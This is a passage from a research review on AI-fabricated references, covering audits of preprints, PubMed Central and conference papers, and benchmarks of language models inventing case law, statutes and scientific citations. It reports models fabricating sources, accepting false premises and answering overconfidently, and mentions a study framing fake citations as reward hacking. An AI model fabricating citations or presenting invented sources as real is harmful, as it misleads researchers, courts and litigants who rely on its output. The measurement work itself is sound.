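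The references that still had no match were not all fabricated. Some were real works in obscure journals, and others contained old-fashioned mistakes. To separate these from AI inventions, the group used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable in all four collections until late 2022, and they treat only the rise above that level as hallucination. They estimate it with a regression:

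$$U_{ivt} = \alpha + \epsilon_t + \gamma_v + \eta_{ivt}$$

$U_{ivt}$ equals 1 if reference $i$, to a work in journal or venue $v$, has no match in month $t$, and 0 otherwise. The term $\gamma_v$ accounts for lasting differences between venues, so a shift towards citing obscure journals does not count as fabrication. The last term, $\eta_{ivt}$, is random error. The main estimate, $\epsilon_t$, is the change in the unmatched share since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

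The method gives the probability that an unmatched reference is fabricated, but it cannot identify which ones are. If the baseline is $u_0$ and the excess in month $t$ is $\epsilon_t$, the probability for that month is $\epsilon_t/(\epsilon_t+u_0)$. For example, a hypothetical baseline of 0.3% and an excess of 0.4% give a probability of four in seven.

| Collection | References | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
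|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

About one in 52 references on SSRN and one in 370 in PubMed Central were fabricated. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, around 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The group suggests that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that produce citations automatically, but this explanation is a guess.

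Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across the four collections. Their data stop in August, so they projected the last four months by fitting an exponential curve to the earlier ones. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the rate is low but the number of references is huge.

Some of the excess may not be hallucination. Catalogues need time to add new works, and papers from 2025 cite more works from 2024 and 2025 than older papers can, so some of their unmatched references may be real but not yet listed. The Google Scholar search should catch most of these. The group also had eight students check 100 unmatched references from each collection by hand, searching the web without AI tools, and the share they judged non-existent broadly agreed with the formula's estimate.

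The link between fabricated references and AI-written text supports the same reading. The group used a detector to estimate how much of the text in a sample of arXiv abstracts was written by a model. Subfields with more estimated AI writing had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held across individual papers.

Several choices lower the estimate. A real title with invented authors passes the test, as does an invented title that three other papers have already cited. The group also left out PubMed Central references to journals that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, which removes real but obscure foreign journals along with any that a model made up.

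### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few wholly machine-written ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. An author who accepts a model's list of suggestions and checks only some of them would produce this pattern.

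The group compared each affected paper with another from the same field and month, counting how much each paper's last author, who in many fields is the senior one, had published up to 2022. After allowing for ordinary errors, last authors on papers with fabricated references had 62% fewer earlier publications on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv and 73% fewer on SSRN, but only 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references.

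By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues think this suggests that AI helps inexperienced or careless researchers produce more papers. Career stage probably explains part of the increase, since someone who began research in 2023 has no earlier papers and their output could only rise from there.

Fabricated references often list invented authors as well as invented titles. On arXiv, the names in fabricated references were 22% less likely to match a real researcher in the field. When they did match, the researchers tended to be well known already, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Male names were overrepresented by 6.4 percentage points, though the group calls this evidence suggestive and had to infer gender from first names.

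The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. If models suggested many of these, their effect on scientific credit may be much larger than the number of fabricated references indicates, because real citations are far more common and do count towards a researcher's record.

### What passes moderation and peer review

Volunteer moderators screen arXiv submissions using automated tools, but they don't systematically check references. In the 30,981 rejected submissions that Zhao and colleagues obtained, the rate of fabricated references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators evidently reject many papers containing fabricated references for other faults. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv pass moderation, because most are in papers that look normal.

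For journals, the group checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references in the preprints were still there after peer review. The estimate covers only papers that journals accepted, so it doesn't show how many papers with bad references they turn away. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with at least one unmatched reference, 3,992 had appeared in a journal or conference by December 2025.

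A journal's prestige offers limited protection against fabricated citations. Rates were clearly lower in the tenth of biomedical journals with the most-cited papers and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, but in between they ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no trend. Fabricated citations also become harder to recognise once published. The group found a growing number of titles on Google Scholar that match no real publication and are listed only because other papers cite them.

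### The *Lancet* audit and a 65-fold gap

In the same month, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published a second audit as a letter to *The Lancet*. It covers nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, far smaller totals than those in the first audit.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that in 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold increase in the share of affected papers since 2023. The twelvefold rise reported in headlines refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 to 51.3.

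Topaz and colleagues started from the PubMed identifier, a number that many references in the archive carry. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, their software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. It filtered out harmless differences and searched four databases for the references that still didn't match. The team classed a reference as fabricated if it was in none of them, and as a reference error if the work existed but had the wrong identifier.

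Three reviewers then checked 500 entries without knowing how the program had classified them. The program's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated was not. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reprints part of the letter, notes that this test could not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the program found.

The two audits used the same archive, yet their rates per reference are far apart. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references, which gives

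$$\frac{4{,}046}{97{,}100{,}000} \approx 0.0042\%$$

or one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 0.27% in August 2025, which is 65 times as high.

Some of the gap comes from the dates. The *Lancet* figure averages over three years, including 2023, when fabrications were rare. In 2025 alone, one paper in 458 was affected. Affected papers had an average of 1.44 fabricated references each, and the team checked about 39 references per paper, so the 2025 rate was roughly 0.008% of references. With that rate, the difference is about 34-fold. Even the *Lancet* rate for early 2026, about 0.013%, is only a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025.

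The identifiers probably explain most of the rest. Topaz and colleagues excluded every reference without a PubMed identifier, 23% of the total according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented article has no identifier, so it could enter the audit only if an author, a model or a publisher's software had attached another article's number. One would therefore expect most fabrications to be in the excluded group, which contains about 28.5 million references. If the true overall rate were 0.27% and nearly all the fabrications were in that group, about 1.2% of its references would be fabricated, which is high but not absurd given the 1.91% on SSRN.

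The two teams also treated doubtful cases in opposite ways. Topaz and colleagues filtered their results to avoid false accusations, so they will have missed some fabrications. Zhao and colleagues counted everything above the baseline, which could include real works that the catalogues had not yet added. The *Lancet* total, about 3,700 references after allowing for the program's mistakes, is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true level in biomedicine, because they looked at the references that the other audit left out and their hand check supported the estimate. They saw no sign of the increase levelling off in August 2025, and the *Lancet* figures were still climbing the following February.

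### Conference papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and several teams have audited conference papers more closely than anyone could audit millions of articles. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, examined every paper from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. A program flagged any reference it could not match exactly, and the researchers checked those by hand, opening the cited volume to the cited page when necessary.

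A search for cited titles that do not exist found none in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers. Those 38 appeared in 13 of 353 papers (3.7%), and all four conferences had some. They include reworded titles of real papers as well as complete inventions. A second test, for references in which more than half of the listed authors were wrong, found none in 2021 and 46 in 2025. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations.

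Bienz and colleagues also report findings by GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. It found more than 100 fabricated citations in published papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. An investigation of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts citations in accepted papers and the second counts submissions, many of which the conference would later reject.

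The number of papers with fabricated references has also risen steeply at conferences on language technology, whose participants study these models. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) reports that Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found 20 such papers at the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

Denny and colleagues audited 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 in their own field, computing education. They used software to narrow these to 464 suspicious ones, which they searched for by hand. Only 30 met their definition of a fabricated reference, which required demonstrably false details, and all 30 were in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers had at least one. These numbers are small enough that a single paper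 can shift them a lot. One paper at a British conference had seven.

Most references that looked wrong had an innocent explanation. Among 828 with a suspicious author list, the most common explanation, in 229 cases, was that the publisher's database had garbled a reference that was correct in the paper. A program that relied on the database would have wrongly attributed these errors to the authors.

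Of the 30 fabricated references, 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least some invented authors. Zhao and colleagues' title search would have accepted all 17. If the proportion is similar elsewhere, searching by title misses more than half of fabricated references. It may miss a larger share as models improve, since a better model is more likely to get the title right. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce a completely invented citation and failed every time, although its references still had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs.

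The most recent papers in any of these audits appeared in the first months of 2026, and authors would have written many of them in 2025. The audits therefore end before Charlotin's count began to fall.

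## Experiments on legal questions and legal drafting

Unlike court records, experiments can provide an error rate, because the researchers choose the questions and check every answer. Some experiments report the share of answers that contain an error, and others report the share of citations that do not exist. The share of answers with an error is usually much higher, because one answer can contain many citations and can also be wrong about the law without inventing any.

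### Questions about real cases

The first large test, now mainly of historical interest, was *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024). The team asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about real American federal cases. None of the models could search. The team drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the federal courts and ran more than 800,000 queries.

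Nine of the 14 tasks, such as identifying which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion, had an answer on record. For these, the error rate is the share of answers that differ from the record. The other five tasks, which included stating the facts and the holding, had no recorded answer, so the team asked the model each question twice, with a setting that lets its answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but a model can also repeat the same mistake, so this method gives only a minimum error rate.

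On the questions with recorded answers, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives a figure of 69% for GPT-3.5. The table gives GPT-4's error rates on some of the tasks.

| Task | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | Trial courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Give the citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
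| Name the opinion's author | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| State the central holding | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

Naming the Supreme Court was easy because the question included the citation, and the *U.S. Reports* print only that court's decisions. Across all tasks and models, error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for trial courts, although GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern when asked for a citation. Among Supreme Court cases, errors fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth and were most common for the oldest and newest cases. Dahl and colleagues concluded that the risk was greatest for people without lawyers, who often need the law of a local trial court.

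The true error rate for holdings was probably well above the minimum. When Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers against Westlaw, they could confirm only 42 as correct.

The 58% figure is an average over a particular mix of tasks, including some that few people need, such as identifying who wrote a randomly chosen opinion. It also depends on the team's decision to count refusals as correct. Asked for a quotation from an appeals court case, GPT-4 had an error rate of 0.1% when given only the question, but 64% when the prompt began with three worked examples. This is probably because it usually declined the bare question, whereas the examples led it to produce a quotation whether or not it had one.

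Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises. When asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, GPT-4 accepted the premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. When asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it had never overruled, GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time. Llama 2 almost never accepted a false premise, but often only because it answered that the real case or judge did not exist.

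Asking a model the same question several times was a poor way to detect these errors. The team measured a model's confidence by how consistent its ten answers to a question were, then compared this with its accuracy. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for PaLM 2, which made more mistakes.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

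Companies that sell legal databases offered retrieval as the remedy. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before running them, so that they could not pick questions to suit the results. They tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, GPT-4 without search, and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. All the answers date from March to May 2024.

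Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam, and 70 depended on a particular place or date. Another 30 were about simple facts of cases. The remaining 22 had false premises. One of these was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

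The researchers first judged whether each answer was correct. If it was, they judged its groundedness, meaning whether its sources supported it. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, is accurate. An answer that says yes but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded. If the answer says yes and cites nothing, it is ungrounded. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was ungrounded or a refusal.

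This definition is much broader than a count of invented cases, and an answer with even one false statement counts as a hallucination. A fourth reviewer, who had not seen the first scores, re-scored 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% |
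| GPT-4 without search | – | – | 43% |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate largely because it seldom gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with nearly half for each of the two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

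A typical failure involved *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about what people convicted of mortgage fraud owe the banks. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that the Court had established that a bank gets back part of its loan money when it receives the collateral. The Court held the opposite, that "any part of the property" refers to the money the bank lost, not the collateral.

Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the retrieved documents were relevant. Lexis+ AI's most common problem was poor retrieval, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinations. False premises caused few errors in any of the tools, a clear improvement on the models in the earlier test, but only 22 questions tested this.

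### Disputes over the 17% to 33% range

The companies' claims depend partly on a narrower definition of hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis's promise was true in the sense that its links led to real documents, but Magesh and colleagues argue that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet the same standard.

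The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, an obscure decision by a different judge, so the answer was useless even though the case is real.

Another objection is that the questions were unusually hard. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions don't represent everything lawyers ask, and say they wanted to test the companies' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. Hard questions are a fair way to test that claim, but the 17% to 33% range doesn't measure how often lawyers' everyday questions get false answers, though the tools made errors even on bar exam questions.

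The study's age is now its bigger limitation. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study, and LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recommends caution because the products tested appear to be older versions. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), which tests models from October 2026, still cites the study's range for commercial tools. Repeating the experiment on current products would be slow because the companies restrict access and the researchers had to paste in every question and grade every answer by hand.

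### Drafting court documents

Most fabricated citations that reach a court come from drafting, not from questions about a named case. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote 92 prompts asking for legal documents like those that had got people into trouble. They tested the prompts on eight ChatGPT models that had each once been the default for free users, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. The description of the experiment mentions no search tool.

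The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. An increase this large over the August 2024 version of GPT-4o would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.001). The eight models averaged about 1,000 citations each, so the lowest rate may be based on only a dozen or so fabrications.

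Newer models also cited more cases per document, and this matters because one fabrication can be enough for a sanction. If each citation has a probability $p$ of being fabricated and errors are independent, the chance that a document with $n$ citations contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A brief with 30 citations would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one fabrication at GPT-4o's rate and about an 87% chance at GPT-5.1's. On average, it would contain 0.4 fabrications at GPT-4o's rate and 2 at GPT-5.1's. Doubling the number of citations to 60 would raise the chance at GPT-4o's rate to 52%.

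Errors probably cluster, because a model that invents one case on an obscure point is likely to invent others on the same point. Fewer briefs would then contain fabrications than if errors were independent, but the affected briefs would contain more of them. In *Mata*, for example, the lawyers filed six invented decisions in support of one argument.

The experiment doesn't explain why the rate rose again. The obscurity of the cited cases doesn't seem to be enough to explain it. Dahl and colleagues found more errors on obscure cases, and newer models cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, but GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and had the lowest fabrication rate. Its cases had a median of about 105 citations from other decisions, compared with over 500 for GPT-3.5.

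The finding also applies only to the default free models. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson conclude that fabrication rates in legal work are probably not improving for free or low-cost models. Many self-represented litigants use those models, but GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

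### Real articles that look invented

The Westlaw check was essential because CourtListener is incomplete. If Liu and colleagues had treated every citation missing from CourtListener as fabricated, they would have calculated a fabrication rate of about 10% for lawyers' briefs written before ChatGPT, higher than GPT-5.1's.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured how much an incomplete database can distort the results. He put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral's Pixtral Large, and Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite. A program extracted the statute articles from their 400 answers, looked each one up in an index of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited, and counted any article missing from the index as a hallucination.

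The first version of the index drew on about 33,000 court decisions, and 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared to be hallucinated. A new version ten weeks later covered 58 million decisions, and the rate for the same 400 answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%. The ranking of the models also changed, but the differences between them were too small to be reliable with either index.

Rarely cited articles are the first to go missing from a small index. If the index includes each recorded citation with probability $q$, an article that courts have cited $k$ times appears in it with probability

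$$1-(1-q)^k$$

The first index held roughly one in 700 of the citations in the second. At that rate, an article with 1,000 citations in the second index has about a three in four chance of appearing in the first, but one with 100 citations has about a one in seven chance. Ovcharov used this calculation to predict the first set of scores from the second index, with an average error of under two percentage points. A model could therefore look unreliable just because it cited less common provisions. One answer about customs violations scored zero although it cited the six consecutive articles of the Customs Code that deal with them.

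Ovcharov used a separate register of legislation to find out which index was right. He had already checked 54 articles that the first index had flagged in answers from a fifth system, which could search, and all 54 were real. The larger index flagged only four articles. Two were fabricated, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. One was real, but no court in the index had cited it. He could not classify the fourth, which may be a repealed provision.

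### Thai statutes, from memory and with search

The most recent large test is *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which built its questions from decisions of three Thai courts. The results, reported in November 2026, cover 500 cases and 33 models, including some of the strongest current ones. Each model had to decide the case, give its reasons and cite the relevant statute sections. It did this once from memory, once with a search tool, and once with a prompt containing the sections the court had relied on.

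The researchers checked the cited sections against a collection of 106,041 sections from 5,912 Thai laws. They counted a citation as fabricated if the law did not exist or had no such section. To avoid the problem Ovcharov describes, they left out citations they could not classify using the collection, such as those to ministerial regulations it lacked.

| Model, answering from memory | Fabricated share of checked citations |
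|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B | 53.0% |

At Fable 5.2's rate, a document with 30 citations would have a 0.6% chance of containing a fabrication. Fable 5.1 produced no fabrications, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.05%. Specialised training did not guarantee a low rate. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a general model that its developer trained further for legal work, still had a rate of 11.1%, down from 14.9% before that training.

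With the search tool, all 13 models available only through their developers' services, including GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, fabricated few or no citations, as did two DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the remaining fabrications came from small models that seldom or never used the tool. One of these, Qwen3-8B, never ran a search and fabricated 19.2% of its citations. A product with access to a database may therefore answer a question without searching it.

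These rates are not directly comparable with the ones for ChatGPT, because a guessed statute section is more likely to exist than a guessed case citation, which needs a matching name, volume and page. Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code has more than 1,500 numbered sections, so a model that picked a low number at random would usually name a real one. Still, the best models almost never named a law that doesn't exist, and nonexistent laws accounted for 82% of all the fabrications in the test.

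### Real citations and wrong answers

A model can also cite a real section and still get the case wrong. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three language models grade the answers on a ten-point scale that Thai bar examiners use. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score with search, 7.78, and scored 7.40 from memory. When the 13 models available only as a service were given the sections the court used, they reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, depending on the model. The remaining errors came from applying the law to the facts.

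Changes in the law also cause errors. In one Thai case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the Social Security Act did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that uses the current text cites the correct section but gives the wrong answer for 2014.

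About 67% of the Thai Supreme Court decisions that the researchers examined cite law that has since changed. In a separate experiment, they gave 13 downloadable models either the current text or the text in force when the court decided the case. Using the current text lowered scores by 0.25 points when the law had been amended and 0.79 when it had been repealed. Changes in wording alone had no effect, so the whole loss for amended law came from changes to the rule itself.

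American evidence on current models is narrower. Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions in which a judge cites a case and states its holding in parentheses. The test hides the holding, and the model must pick it from five similar options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 items he replaced the correct holding with one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer.

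Six language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did worst. GPT-6 Luna was wrong in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. When the correct holding was present, all six chose "none of these" only 2% to 8% of the time, so their main fault was answering too readily.

A multiple-choice test is an artificial way to measure this, because listing options encourages a model to pick one, and a lawyer who asks an open question does not supply four misleading holdings. Demir also used inexpensive models without search, on their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models may do much better. But the task resembles a common situation in legal research, where a search returns several cases on the right subject but none that supports the point.

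## Experiments on scientific references

In a widely cited 2023 experiment, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics, then tried to find all 636 works the reviews cited. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026). The fabrications often attached real researchers' names to titles that don't exist. Many citations to real works also contained substantial errors, as *Science at LLM Speed* notes.

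Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to conflict on how much has changed since then. In one, models released in 2026 fabricated about a third of the references they were asked for. In the other, researchers reran the 2023 prompts, and two recent models rarely fabricated anything.

### One missing reference

Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, also led the first of these studies, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team tested the models directly, because an audit of published papers can't show which models invent references or how often. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full, with title, authors, journal, year and a PubMed number or DOI.

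The 26 models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web. Repeated runs produced 24,518 responses. A program searched four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar) for each title, and the researchers reviewed every possible match by hand. They sorted the responses into four classes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Share of responses |
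|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title belongs to a real paper, and the PubMed number or DOI leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title belongs to a real paper, but no number or DOI leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in the four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to give a reference | 1.7% |

In one partial match, a model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease but with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. The five models first released in 2026 did better than the group as a whole but still fabricated 35.3% of their responses.

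The verifiable references still contained errors. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. The models usually gave the correct first author and invented the rest. They could have avoided this by writing "et al." after the first name, which the researchers accepted as correct. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field.

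Claude Opus 4.6 did best on that measure, with 54.6%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost as many verifiable references as Opus 4.6 (76.6% against 77.6%), but it got the authors right in only 28.7% of them, compared with 78.7% for Opus. 19.9% of Sonnet's responses were correct in every field. A title search like Zhao and colleagues' would make the two Claude models look about equally reliable.

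Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses. But it declined 52.1% of the requests, saying that it could not supply reliable details. As a share of the responses in which it gave a reference, its fabrication rate was

$$\frac{10.2}{100-52.1} \approx 21.3\%$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3% of requests and fabricated 13.0% of its responses. Someone who wants as few false references as possible would therefore prefer Opus 4.8, but each reference it gave was more likely to be fabricated than one from Sonnet 4.5. This is a little surprising, because if Opus 4.8 had declined mainly the requests it could not answer, the references it did give should have been unusually reliable. The comparison is rough because the number of runs and the passages covered varied between models.

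### The 2023 prompts on newer models

In the second study, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) examined how long published findings about language models stay true. They retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and compared the finding's strength in September 2026 with the original result. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

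By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, including Walters and Wilder's. When Queen and Zou sent the 2023 prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely fabricated a citation. Turner's commentary *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), published the next day, describes the current frontier as "at or approaching zero".

The finding could be labelled "expired" even if models still fabricated about one citation in ten, since a fifth of 55% is 11%. The label also describes a trend across many models, and Queen and Zou report that some still fabricate citations. The results for GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are therefore better evidence of progress than the label. Two related findings, on hallucinations in niche subjects and on invented software package names, had only weakened.

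### Why the two results differ

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different models on different tasks. The difference in models is the best-supported explanation. Queen and Zou kept the prompts the same, so the fall from GPT-3.5's 55% must come from the newer systems, including any tools attached to them. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are also a generation newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were among the strongest models in the biomedical test. That gap of a few months is small for this research, since published comparisons of language models test models with a median age of 474 days, according to *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026).

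Wherever Topaz and colleagues tested several sizes of model from one developer, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a verifiable reference 13.1% of the time, against 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout did so 2.2% of the time, against 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of its responses and never produced a verifiable reference. The overall figure of 55.4% therefore depends heavily on which models the team included, and it isn't an estimate of what a typical user would see. GPT-5.5, for example, gave a verifiable reference 75.8% of the time, so it fabricated at most 24.2% of its responses.

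That is still far from zero, and the task probably explains some of the remaining difference. A model writing a literature review can choose what to cite, whereas the biomedical test demanded a reference for one particular place in a text. Suppose 200 papers would suit a review and a model remembers 10% of them accurately. It has 20 papers to choose from, which is plenty for a short review. But if only three papers would support a particular sentence, the chance that it remembers none of them is

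$$(1-0.1)^3 \approx 73\%$$

In that situation the model can decline, cite a real but less relevant paper, or invent one. Topaz and colleagues did not judge relevance, so they would have counted a poorly chosen real paper as verifiable.

Models tend to cite highly cited papers when they can choose their own references. Naser's audit asked ten models for references on set topics. The real papers they cited had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130, depending on the model, compared with medians between 50 and 100 for the fields themselves. But models can still fabricate references when they have a free choice. In 2023, GPT-3.5 could choose which papers to cite and still invented more than half of its citations.

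In 50 of the 69 biomedical passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a fabricated one from a published paper. Some of those passages may make claims that no real paper supports, which would make an invented answer more likely. The other 19 passages had real references and served as controls, but the main results combine the two groups. The researchers adjusted each model's results to the intended mix of 50 and 19, which made little difference. That adjustment corrects for uneven sampling but doesn't show whether the 50 passages were harder.

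The models showed no sign of repeating the published fabrications. The titles they generated had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the PubMed numbers and DOIs almost never matched. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a design that would separate the possible causes better, with some questions that have no correct citation and others whose correct citation is a real but obscure paper. Running GPT-6.1-Sol on the 69 biomedical passages would also show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the task.

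### How the request affects the answer

Naser's audit gives more direct evidence on the effect of the prompt. It covered 69,557 citations that models produced in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Its main fabrication rates range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but many of the citations counted as fabricated refer to real papers.

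Naser scored each citation out of 100 against the closest record in three databases. The title was worth 60 points, and the authors and year 20 each. A citation needed 80 points to count as real. One with the right title, the wrong year and half the authors wrong would score about 70 and count as hallucinated, even though the paper exists. In a sample of 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, a language model with web search classified 71 as genuine.

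Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, with rates for the ten models ranging from 9.3% to 23.8%. The rates at this threshold are closer to this report's definition of fabrication, because those at the original threshold also include real papers with badly garbled details.

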